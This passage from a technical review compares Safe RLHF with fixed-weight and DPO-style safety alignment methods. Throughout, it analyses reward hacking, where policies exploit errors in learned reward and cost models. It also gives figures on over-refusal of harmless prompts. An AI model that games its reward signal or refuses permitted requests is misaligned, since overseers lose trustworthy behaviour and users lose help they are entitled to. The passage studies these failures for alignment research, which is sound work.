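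Their method of choosing policies would also have hidden much of the effect. They warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, so for every method, including the ablations, they compared versions of the policy from throughout training and picked one that had trained enough without over-optimizing. This is sensible when the goal is a good model, but it means that GPT-4 compared policies from before exploitation became obvious. The comparison would not have shown whether one method was far more resistant than the other under longer training.

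The selection may have worked less well for Safe RLHF. The researchers chose versions using a small human evaluation, plus a reward model and a cost model trained on separate labels from all three rounds. Those labels overlapped with the ones used to train Safe RLHF's own models, so both sets of models could make the same mistakes. A response that the training models wrongly scored well might also score well with the models used for selection. The same check was more independent for the single-preference policy.

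The ablation also changed the labels, the models and the multiplier together. The agreement figures support the idea that separate questions give cleaner labels, and the win rates suggest a better balance between the two aims, but neither result isolates a benefit from having two models.

### How retraining can limit exploitation

Safe RLHF also defends against exploitation by training a new cost model each round, using responses sampled from the current policy. This defense doesn't depend on separating reward from cost. If the policy learns a phrase that earns too low a cost, that phrase will appear often in the responses sampled for the next round. Annotators will label those responses harmful, and the next cost model can learn not to lower the cost for that phrase.

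One example in the paper may have arisen this way. A red-teamer asked Beaver-v1, the policy after round one, about the ideal murder weapon. The model refused, suggested a concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then refused again. This response could get a low cost score for its refusals and a high reward score for its information. Beaver-v3 refused the same question without suggesting a weapon. Exploitation is only one possible explanation, because Dai and colleagues don't report the learned scores for these responses. They describe these partial refusals as an intermediate stage in becoming both helpful and harmless.

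Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide better evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which tested retraining directly. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The gold judge also provided the preference labels, so any difference between its scores and the smaller reward model's was an error by the smaller one. They repeated the cycle four times, each time collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses.

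In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy with the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model couldn't easily undo what the policy had already learned, partly because long training had made the policy's responses less varied, leaving fewer alternatives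 to reinforce.

Dai and colleagues took the riskier option of starting each round from the last policy and measuring the KL penalty from there. If a response became 100 times more likely in each of three rounds, it would be a million times more likely overall. With their β of 0.1, the penalty in the last round would be only about 0.46 points, compared with about 1.38 if it were measured from Alpaca-7B. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves within a round, but the movement can accumulate across rounds. Choosing an earlier version of the policy whenever training went too far would have reduced the danger, since each new round then started from a policy that hadn't visibly over-optimized.

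Retraining the cost model also gets harder as the policy becomes safer. Both responses were harmful in 13,687 of about 31,000 pairs in round one, but in only 1,973 of about 33,000 by round three, so the new cost model had far fewer harmful responses from the current policy to learn from. Retraining doesn't necessarily make the cost model more accurate. Its accuracy on safety labels was 95.62% in round one, 84.54% in round two and 85.88% in round three. Each figure comes from that round's own data, and the later rounds included red-team prompts, so harder cases may explain the fall.

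None of this requires a separate cost model. Wolf and colleagues used only one kind of preference, and retraining still narrowed the gap between the learned score and the gold judge. Retraining a blended model for three rounds on the same red-team prompts would have given the same opportunity to correct its mistakes, but Dai and colleagues trained their single-preference policy on data from only one round.

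## Does an adaptive multiplier beat a fixed weight on the same two models?

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on R − νC with a constant ν, apparently using the same labels and learned scores as Safe RLHF. Any advantage for Safe RLHF should therefore come from its adaptive multiplier or from something else that changes with it.

It isn't certain that the two methods used the same cost model. Dai and colleagues write that Safe RLHF reduces to this baseline if one removes the cost model's ability to classify responses and stops updating the multiplier. They may only mean that a constant weight makes no use of the cost model's zero point. But if the baseline's cost model was trained without safety labels, its scores were probably less accurate, since those labels had raised accuracy on harmlessness comparisons by about five percentage points. The baseline's formula uses the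 same symbol for the cost model as Safe RLHF does, which suggests that the cost model was the same.

### What "reward shaping" means here

Dai and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell for the name "reward shaping". That paper is about *potential-based shaping*, which gives a learner a bonus for each step to a more promising position and a penalty for each step back. Over a whole episode, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting point, so the best policy stays the same, whereas subtracting νC is supposed to change it.

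Researchers also use the phrase for transforming a single reward so that further increases add little once the score is very high. That technique is meant to reduce exploitation, whereas a fixed weight on cost only sets the balance between two scores.

### The seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every weight except 1 and 2, the policy improved on one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those policies still improved less than Safe RLHF did.

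This is puzzling because, in theory, some constant weight gives the same best policy as the constrained problem, so Safe RLHF shouldn't beat every fixed weight if both methods reach their optimum and the judge measures R and C.

### A missing weight or a different judge

Dai and colleagues may have left the right weight out of their grid. Huang and colleagues trained eight fixed-weight policies using Safe RLHF's starting model and first-round reward and cost models, and six of their weights weren't in that grid. Five of their results show where the choice of weight matters most.

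| Fixed weight | Predicted fall in average cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.0 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

At a weight of 0.10, the policy became more harmful than Alpaca-7B, according to the cost model. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.75 lowered the predicted cost by more than four points, while the increase from 1.25 to 2.0 lowered it by less than one. Dai and colleagues tried only one weight between 0.01 and 1, and three above 2, where there was probably little left to gain.

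Even so, a coarse grid of weights can't explain a policy that does better on both R and C. Raising the weight on cost lowers the best policy's expected cost but also its expected reward after the KL penalty, so a weight of 0.8 would give a more helpful but more harmful policy than a weight of 1. If Safe RLHF beat the weight-1 policy on both scores, no other fixed weight could have matched it.

But Dai and colleagues compared the policies by GPT-4's ratings, which may not trade off in the same way. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings of different policies tended to rise together. They suggest this was because their test questions were safety-sensitive and GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful. If the same was true of Dai and colleagues' ratings, both could peak at a weight they didn't try, and a policy near that peak would beat its neighbors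 on both.

The choice of prompts supports this explanation. Dai and colleagues' evaluation set included red-teaming prompts and questions written for their 14 harm categories. Huang and colleagues instead measured helpfulness on ordinary requests, and GPT-4's judgments there did show a trade-off. Higher weights tended to make policies safer but less helpful.

### What else changes in the training loss

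Safe RLHF also handles the KL penalty differently from ordinary RLHF. Dai and colleagues put half the penalty on the reward and half on the cost, then divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. Apart from the details of clipping, the policy is then training on

(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(policy / starting policy)

Multiplying by 1 + λ to remove the division gives the usual objective with a penalty of β(1 + λ)/2 in place of β, so the penalty rises and falls with the multiplier. The baseline's formula, R − νC, has no such division. If the baseline runs used the ordinary penalty, the two methods optimized different objectives at almost every weight.

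The next table shows how strongly each score would affect the best policy at β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used for Safe RLHF. Each entry is the amount a one-point improvement in the score adds to the natural log of a response's weight.

| Weight on cost | Fixed weight: reward | Fixed weight: cost | Safe RLHF: reward | Safe RLHF: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
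| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

The two methods agree only at a weight of 1. If Safe RLHF's multiplier settled at 0.5, matching it would take a fixed weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.075, so trying more weights at the same β would never reproduce it. At a weight of 100, the KL penalty would barely limit how far the policy moved to lower its cost, which could help explain why that run went wrong. But the division can't explain why a weight of 1 did worse than a multiplier close to 1, and it makes only a modest difference at a weight of 2.

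PPO's limit on the size of each update may also have worked differently. With the limit Dai and colleagues set, PPO normally stops encouraging a change once a token has become about 10% more or less likely. Their published formulas limit the reward and cost losses separately, and both take the smaller of the limited and unlimited values. This rule works for the reward, which the policy should raise, but for the cost, which it should lower, the rule leaves the incentive in place beyond the limit.

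Suppose λ is 1 and a token raises reward by one point and lowers cost by one point. With a limit on the combined score, training would stop raising the token's probability after a 10% increase, but with the printed losses it would continue at half strength. If the training code followed the printed formula, Safe RLHF could take larger steps towards low cost than a baseline with one combined limit. The formula may also simply contain a mistake.

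Safe RLHF separately estimates the expected reward and cost of a partly written response. This is useful when λ changes, because neither estimate depends on λ. With a constant weight ν, one estimate of R − νC can replace both, so separate estimates probably account for little of the gap.

### A weight that changes during training

The multiplier could still have helped by changing at the right times. It started the first round at 1, where an average cost five points over the limit raises λ by about 5% in one update, and an average two points under lowers it by about 2%. Training can therefore focus on removing harmful responses first and return to helpfulness once the average cost is low enough. Dai and colleagues credit this adjustment with preventing over-optimization of harmlessness.

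A constant weight rewards lower cost throughout the run, even when a response is already well within the safe range. With ν at 2, the policy gains as much from lowering a response's cost from −5 to −8 as from raising its reward by six points. At the true optimum, this wouldn't favor an adaptive weight, because a smaller constant would balance reward and cost correctly. But a neural network trained for a few epochs may stop far from the optimum, and then the order in which it learns to raise reward and lower cost can affect the result.

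Theory doesn't guarantee that the adaptive method produces a better final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that the usual alternating updates generally have guarantees only for the average over training, while developers deploy the final policy. The proof for fixed weights doesn't fully cover neural networks either.

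To test whether the timing of weight changes matters, one could record λ throughout a Safe RLHF run, then train a new policy with the same sequence of weights, regardless of the new policy's measured cost. Another run could keep the weight fixed at the average of that sequence, with the same loss and KL penalty. If the replayed sequence did better than the fixed average, the difference would be due to the schedule. If only the original run did well, adjusting λ in response to measured cost would matter.

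### Computing the weight once

After computing λ for a policy, Huang and colleagues randomly picked a winner from each pair of responses, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to R − λC. They then ran DPO on these artificial preferences.

Huang and colleagues compared their fixed-weight policies with Beaver-v1, the policy from the first round of Safe RLHF, and with policies trained by DPO on helpfulness or safety alone. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B. They report that their fixed-weight policies were the safest of all the methods tested at any given level of helpfulness.

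This is good evidence that a well-chosen constant can compete with an adaptive multiplier, because Beaver-v1 was trained with the same reward and cost models. It doesn't show that a constant is better, because Huang and colleagues used DPO where Safe RLHF used PPO, and they trained on different prompts. They also compared a range of fixed-weight policies with a single Safe RLHF policy, trained to one cost limit. A fair test would train Safe RLHF to several cost limits and compare the two curves.

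The method also needs about 100 responses per prompt to compute the weight reliably. With fewer, it tended to choose too large a λ, especially for strict safety targets. The number of prompts mattered less, and the estimate stabilized at around 600 prompts. Even with the extra sampling, the method appears faster than adapting λ during training. Each policy took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, and Huang and colleagues guess that Safe RLHF would need 40 to 60 hours on a faster one, though they found no reported running time to confirm this.

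### A second test of fixed and adaptive weights

Du and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights within one method. They first trained a policy for helpfulness with DPO, used it in place of a reward model, and then trained new policies on harm comparisons with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. For the adaptive version, they trained the λ = 2 policy for 20 more steps, using one of the Safe RLHF group's cost models to update λ. They report that this extra training took less than an hour and significantly improved the policy.

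The adaptive version had further training and an additional cost model, so we can't attribute the improvement to the changing weight alone. To isolate the weight's effect, Du and colleagues would need to train the λ = 2 policy for the same 20 steps with the same cost model, keeping λ at 2.

Safe RLHF's own tables also conflict with the claim. Both results below come from its first-round reward and cost models on the same test set, and higher is better in both columns.

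| Policy | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive, at the chosen cost limit | −3.05 | −9.96 |

The fixed policy is far ahead on both, although the text and charts present the adaptive version as stronger. Raising the cost limit from 1.495 to 1.5 also improved the adaptive version's helpfulness score by 5.7 points. Noise or a reporting error seems a more likely explanation than such a small change in the limit, and either would make these results weak evidence for adapting the weight.

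Beaver-v3 beat both versions on the safety test set. But it had been through three rounds of training with fresh labels, so its lead doesn't show that an adaptive multiplier is better either.

### Better balance is not resistance to exploitation

Even if the adaptive multiplier clearly outperformed a fixed weight, that wouldn't show that it resists exploitation. Both methods train the policy on the same reward and cost models, and at the same weight they expose the policy to the same errors. The multiplier can reduce exposure to the cost model's errors by giving cost less weight, but a smaller fixed weight does this too.

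*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constrained problem is equivalent to finding the policy that does best against the worst multiplier in a suitable set. Another kind of robust training uses a set of possible reward functions instead. Safe RLHF varies the weight but takes the cost model's scores as given, so it protects against a badly chosen weight but not against a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe.

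Some of the failures at extreme weights may still have involved exploitation. At a weight of 100, a cautionary phrase that lowers the learned cost by 0.1 counts as much as ten points of reward, whether or not it makes the answer safer. Dai and colleagues describe these runs as "over-optimizing one objective", which could mean that a policy became very safe and unhelpful, or that it learned to lower its cost score without giving safer answers. Plotting learned cost against a trusted judge's harm ratings for all seven policies would help distinguish the two.

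Huang and colleagues found that larger weights, up to 2, tended to improve safety according to both the cost model and GPT-4, which is somewhat reassuring. But their policies learned from pairs of responses collected in advance. PPO keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes, which gives the policy more chances to find the cost model's mistakes.

An adaptive multiplier can be used against exploitation if its target is set using a gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one version, based on work by Moskovitz and colleagues. Researchers first train policies without a KL penalty and use the gold model to find the learned score beyond which further optimization stops helping. They then train a new policy to stay close to its starting point while a multiplier holds it to that score. This version has one reward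 model and no cost model, so its protection comes from using the gold model to decide when to stop.

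## What do comparisons with single-preference DPO show?

DPO can learn from separate helpfulness and harm labels without a reward model, a cost model or a changing multiplier. If a DPO method that uses both kinds of label does as well as Safe RLHF, the labels may account for much of Safe RLHF's success. Researchers have tested this on models of up to 13 billion parameters, mostly with data from the Safe RLHF group.

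### The score inside the policy

DPO learns a score for each response, its *implicit reward*, β · log(policy(y) / start(y)). Training fits only the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so very different policies can have the same loss.

Suppose responses A and B both start with a probability of 10%, an annotator prefers A, and β is 0.1. If training raises A to 20% and lowers B to 5%, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The loss would fall by the same amount if A dropped to 5% and B to 1.25%, because A would still be four times as likely as B. Almost 14 percentage points of probability would then move to responses that no annotator had compared.

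*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) reports a pronounced fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO training of Google's Gemma-2 model. Researchers call this kind of fall *likelihood displacement*.

### Exploitation without a reward model

A policy trained with DPO has no separate scoring model whose mistakes it could learn to exploit. But DPO's implicit reward can still be wrong, and an error there distorts the policy just as the same error in a reward model would.

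In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues bound how far a policy can break a safety limit when DPO learns both helpfulness and safety. Even if the policy meets the limit according to its own safety estimate, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the estimation errors divided by β. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that the true scores have a simple linear form, but it shows that training without a cost model can still miss harm.

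The penalty on moving away from the starting policy can also be weaker than it looks. Most pairs have only one label, so annotators appear to prefer one response 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula can match that rate only with an infinite gap between the two rewards, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap, whatever the value of β. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a fixed target for the gap instead.

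Earlier work found that true quality could rise and then fall under direct methods such as DPO, as it does under RLHF. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw a related failure when they varied β on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At β = 0.01, DPO's responses became so poor that the rate of successful attacks was no longer a useful measure of safety. This is consistent with overoptimization, but unstable training could also explain it.

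Exploitation is harder to observe with DPO than with PPO, because DPO's implicit reward changes with every update, while PPO trains the policy against a fixed reward model. To detect exploitation in DPO, researchers would need to plot a trusted judge's ratings against how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### Ways to use both labels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs that have a helpfulness comparison and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. They apply a simple rule:

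- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If only the less helpful response is safe, swap the order.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

They then run DPO on the result, with an optional margin that requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe responses. If the safety labels are right and the starting policy can always give a safe response, the best policy never gives an unsafe one. This guarantee is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost.

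A cost model's false alarms and missed harms reappear in SafeDPO as labelling errors. If an annotator mistakenly marks a safe response as unsafe, SafeDPO pushes that response's probability towards zero. If an annotator marks a harmful response as safe, that response competes with others labelled safe on helpfulness alone.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that SafeDPO belongs to a family of methods that share an ideal policy but weight pairs differently during training. When the policy's safety-adjusted odds are 100 to 1 against the right response, SafeDPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99, while the version of BSO they prefer gives it a weight of about 63. They acknowledge that BSO inherits any noise or bias in the labels.

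Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, trains for one aim and then the other. It relies on a property of exponentials:

start(y) · e^((R − λC)/β) = start(y) · e^(R/β) · e^(−λC/β)

The first two factors on the right describe a policy trained only for helpfulness. SACPO starts from that policy and runs DPO again on harmlessness comparisons, with β/λ in place of β. Developers choose λ by hand. In theory the order of the two stages doesn't matter, and in practice the two orders gave broadly comparable results, with larger gaps at some settings.

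*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) combines helpfulness and safety labels into one target for the gap between the more helpful response and the less helpful one. With the paper's settings, the target is proportional to 0.5 if both responses are safe, 1 if only the more helpful one is safe, and −1 if only the less helpful one is safe. If both are harmful, it is −0.5, so BFPO trains the model to favor the less helpful of two harmful responses, whereas SafeDPO learns nothing from such pairs.

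Unlike the others, Suan pairs a safe response with an unsafe one and does not compare helpfulness. The next table compares these methods with Safe RLHF and the primal-dual method that Du and colleagues tested with fixed and adaptive weights.

| Method | Separate labels? | Separate learned models? | Adaptive multiplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one kind of label | No | No | No |
| Suan | No, safety labels only | No | No |
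| SafeDPO, BSO and BFPO | Yes, helpfulness comparisons and safety labels | No | No |
| SACPO | Yes, comparisons for each aim | No, but it trains in two stages | No |
| Du and colleagues' method | Yes, comparisons for each aim | No reward model; a cost model helped update λ in the experiment | Yes |
| Fixed weighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### One label at a time

Kim and colleagues compared several of these methods on a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model, after fine-tuning it on about 27,000 examples from the Safe RLHF group's data. They scored responses with that group's "unified" reward and cost models and, separately, with GPT-4. The reward model's helpfulness scores in the table range from 0 for the starting model to 10 for the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels.

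| Training | Helpfulness, reward model | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

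DPO on helpfulness labels made the model less safe than it was before DPO. The labels didn't reward avoiding harm, and the policy did what they rewarded, so this isn't reward hacking. The failure comes from leaving harm out of the objective, and adding any reasonable measure of harm should help.

For the row on pairs with a safe winner, Kim and colleagues removed every pair whose more helpful response was unsafe. This filtering alone raised the share of safe responses only slightly above the starting model's. SafeDPO keeps the removed pairs whose other response was safe and reverses their ranking. Even without its extra margin, it reached a share of safe responses comparable to Safe RLHF's. The pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict therefore seem to supply most of the useful information about harm, but helpfulness labels rank the unsafe response first.

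DPO on harmlessness labels was much safer, but still well behind Safe RLHF. When Kim and colleagues used safety labels to add SafeDPO's margin to this baseline, its share of safe responses rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, and its helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4. Safety labels also made Dai and colleagues' cost model better at harmlessness comparisons. Both results suggest that harmlessness labels and safety labels complement each other, whether they train a separate cost model or the policy itself.

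Zhang and colleagues found a sharper conflict between safety and helpfulness with Mistral-7B. They measured safety by running an independent classifier on responses to harmful prompts, and helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction-following.

| Training | AlpacaEval score | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data | 4.3 | 96.9% |
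| DPO, both datasets mixed | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets mixed | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

The mixed dataset treated the more helpful response as the winner in one half and the safer response as the winner in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO learned mainly from the helpfulness half. That can't fully explain why the model trained on the mixture was less safe than the one trained only on helpfulness data. The helpfulness-only model was Zephyr, an existing public model trained through a different process, so the difference in safety may not come from the data alone.

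### How much depends on the loss

IPO and DPO used the same mixed data in that experiment, but IPO gave harmless responses more than twice as often. So DPO's poor results on combined data don't prove that one score can't represent both aims. Part of the problem may be how DPO learns from conflicting pairs.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models with Suan and with DPO on the same kind of safe–unsafe pairs, so their results also test the effect of the loss. Suan makes smaller updates for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. It also penalizes changes in each response's probability separately, while DPO depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The next table shows the published results averaged over eight models from different developers. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Another language model rated quality from 1 to 5.

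| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Quality, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 39.6% | 4.2% | 4.3 |
| DPO, safety labels | 4.8% | 25.3% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.4 |

Models trained with DPO refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of prompts that only sound dangerous. Suan cut the refusal rate to 7.4% without any helpfulness labels. It also allowed more than twice as many successful attacks as DPO, so the improvement may come partly from being more permissive in general, though the higher quality score suggests that this isn't the only reason.

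SafeDPO did much worse on quality in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiment than Kim and colleagues' results would suggest. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained only small added layers on compressed versions of the models, which may have suited SafeDPO badly. Nguyen and colleagues found that BSO was also sensitive to its settings. In a half-billion-parameter model, too large a safety penalty reduced both helpfulness and safety, and weighting safe–unsafe pairs too heavily made both collapse.

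### Whether DPO matches Safe RLHF

Human judges give the clearest evidence of a match. Kim and colleagues had five annotators label two responses per method to each of 100 test questions.

| Training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

SafeDPO reached almost the same balance between helpfulness and safety as Safe RLHF, without a reward model, cost model or adaptive multiplier. Its training took about 23 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF, including the time to train the reward and cost models.

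The annotators also rated the starting model far more helpful than either trained policy, whereas the reward model and GPT-4 had rated it less helpful. Kim and colleagues had told the annotators to count a direct answer to a harmful request as helpful but harmful. They note that the Safe RLHF data often label such answers less helpful. So the dataset's helpfulness labels partly reflect judgments about harm, even though its annotators labeled helpfulness and harm separately.

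SafeDPO and Safe RLHF match less closely on XSTest. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the benchmark's 200 dangerous prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's stricter rule, under which no unsafe response is acceptable. The difference may simply reflect a more permissive balance in Safe RLHF.

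Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests and safety on 83 provocative ones to avoid a common problem. When they had used dangerous prompts for both, GPT-4 rated very safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. With separate prompts, GPT-4 preferred SACPO to Safe RLHF on both measures. SACPO used about the same amount of data as the first round of Safe RLHF and less than the later rounds.

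BFPO also outscored Safe RLHF's final policy, Beaver-v3, by 13.3 to 1.0 on AlpacaEval, and its safety average was slightly better. This is weak evidence about the training methods, because BFPO started from Mistral-7B and Beaver-v3 from the weaker Alpaca-7B.

Kim and colleagues' version of Safe RLHF may not be the strongest possible baseline either. They had to reduce its batch size to fit in memory, and its results varied much more than SafeDPO's across three runs. Their attempt to reproduce Huang and colleagues' fixed-weight method was even less successful. At a weight of 2, only 49.8% of responses were safe according to the unified cost model, although Huang and colleagues had reported a large fall in cost at that weight. Either the method is fragile or the reproduction missed something important.

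### When Safe RLHF's own scorers are the judges

Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used the Safe RLHF group's unified reward and cost models as judges. Those judges learned from data closely related to the evaluated models' training data, so they may share its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4, a language model from a different developer, to judge results on their three-billion-parameter model, and BSO again outperformed Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO.

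Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by rescoring the same methods with the group's first-round reward and cost models, which closely resemble the ones used to train Safe RLHF. With these judges, Safe RLHF appeared far better than every other method. Its harmlessness score was 11.8, compared with 7.7 for SafeDPO, and its helpfulness score was about twice that of DPO trained on helpfulness alone. With the unified models, Safe RLHF scored lower than SafeDPO on both measures, and its helpfulness score was less than half that of helpfulness-only DPO.

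This is direct evidence that Safe RLHF's policy had overoptimized its learned scores, even though the method used separate reward and cost models and an adaptive multiplier. It also shows that a second scorer trained on nearly the same data may miss the errors, since the policy's inflated scores carried over to close copies of its reward and cost models. Most of the inflation was in how safe the responses appeared. The share scored on the safe side of zero hardly changed, at 91.3% with the first-round cost model and 89.0% with the unified one.

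The test doesn't show whether a blended reward model would have done better or worse. To find out, Kim and colleagues would have needed to train another policy with PPO against a single score and have the same two sets of judges evaluate it.

### What a match says about the labels

If SafeDPO and SACPO can match Safe RLHF, then separate reward and cost models aren't needed to balance helpfulness and safety well, at least on these models and data. The results fit the view that much of the benefit comes from labeling the two separately.

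These comparisons don't support going back to one overall preference. SafeDPO, BSO and BFPO each produce a single implicit score, but they build it from two kinds of label using a fixed rule. Developers can inspect and change that rule, which they can't do with an annotator's overall verdict. None of the comparisons included DPO trained on such verdicts, so they don't measure how much the separate labels add.

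Equal helpfulness and safety also don't imply equal resistance to exploitation, because the training methods differ. In these experiments, DPO learned *offline*, from a fixed set of responses, while Safe RLHF learned *online*, from new responses that gave its policy more chances to find the scorers' mistakes. DPO may look less prone to exploitation only because it searches less, and its policy can still drift towards responses that nobody has judged.

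Researchers could separate these effects by training one reward model on SafeDPO's reordered pairs and optimizing a policy against it with PPO. Safe RLHF would then differ from this setup mainly in its two models and adaptive multiplier, since both policies would learn online from separately labeled data.

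## What happens when a more trusted judge measures exploitation?

Kim and colleagues found inflated scores in a Safe RLHF policy by rescoring it after training. Researchers need repeated measurements during training, from a judge not used to train the policy, to see when exploitation starts and whether a different kind of scorer delays it. They have run such experiments on single scores, averages of several scores and scores with upper limits, but apparently not on a helpfulness reward paired with a harm cost, so the evidence about Safe RLHF is indirect.

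### The gold-judge protocol

Most of these experiments follow a protocol from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Experimenters treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They sample pairs of responses, let the gold model pick the better one in each pair, and train a smaller *proxy* reward model on those choices. Then they optimize the policy against the proxy alone. During optimization, they score the policy's responses with both models and plot the two scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

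In the original experiment, the gold model had six billion parameters and the proxies had between three million and three billion. Each proxy learned from up to 90,000 comparisons.

The researchers optimized with PPO and also with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the starting policy has an exact formula:

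KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 405, the distance from the starting policy is about 5. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under that policy, so its search stays nearby, whereas PPO has no such limit.

Gold scores followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

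The constants α and β are fitted to each experiment. α describes the early gains, and β, which is not the KL penalty here, describes how quickly exploitation cancels them. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples per prompt, and would return to its starting value at d = 4.

Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A fixed budget buys fewer comparisons when the score is split, because asking annotators two questions about each pair costs more than asking one.

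The experiment also shows that random error alone can't explain the fall in gold scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

points of true score. With equal variances that is half a point, so the policy improves less than its proxy score suggests, but it never gets worse. A falling gold score requires a different kind of error, such as a proxy that is much less accurate on responses unlike its training data.

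### Several scorers of the same kind

Adding a second scorer can help even if it measures the same thing as the first. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. They ran one version of the experiment with gold labels and another with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among annotators.

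They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. In best-of-n with the smaller reward models, all three methods beat a typical single model, by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones. But averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. If one of five models scores a bad response ten points too high, the average is two points too high, while the lowest score is unaffected.

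Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious methods reduced it on their own, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Safe RLHF has no comparable protection, since R and C can't be used to check each other. A developer could train several reward models and several cost models, then use the lowest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost. That would add caution about errors, but only because each quality would have several models, not because the two qualities are separated.

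### Overall preference plus attribute ratings

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing separate scores by combining a preference model with a model of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They used gemma-2B-it, a two-billion-parameter Google model, as both the policy and the base for the reward models. The overall preferences came from the Skywork80K dataset and the attribute ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the attribute ratings added labels but no new responses.

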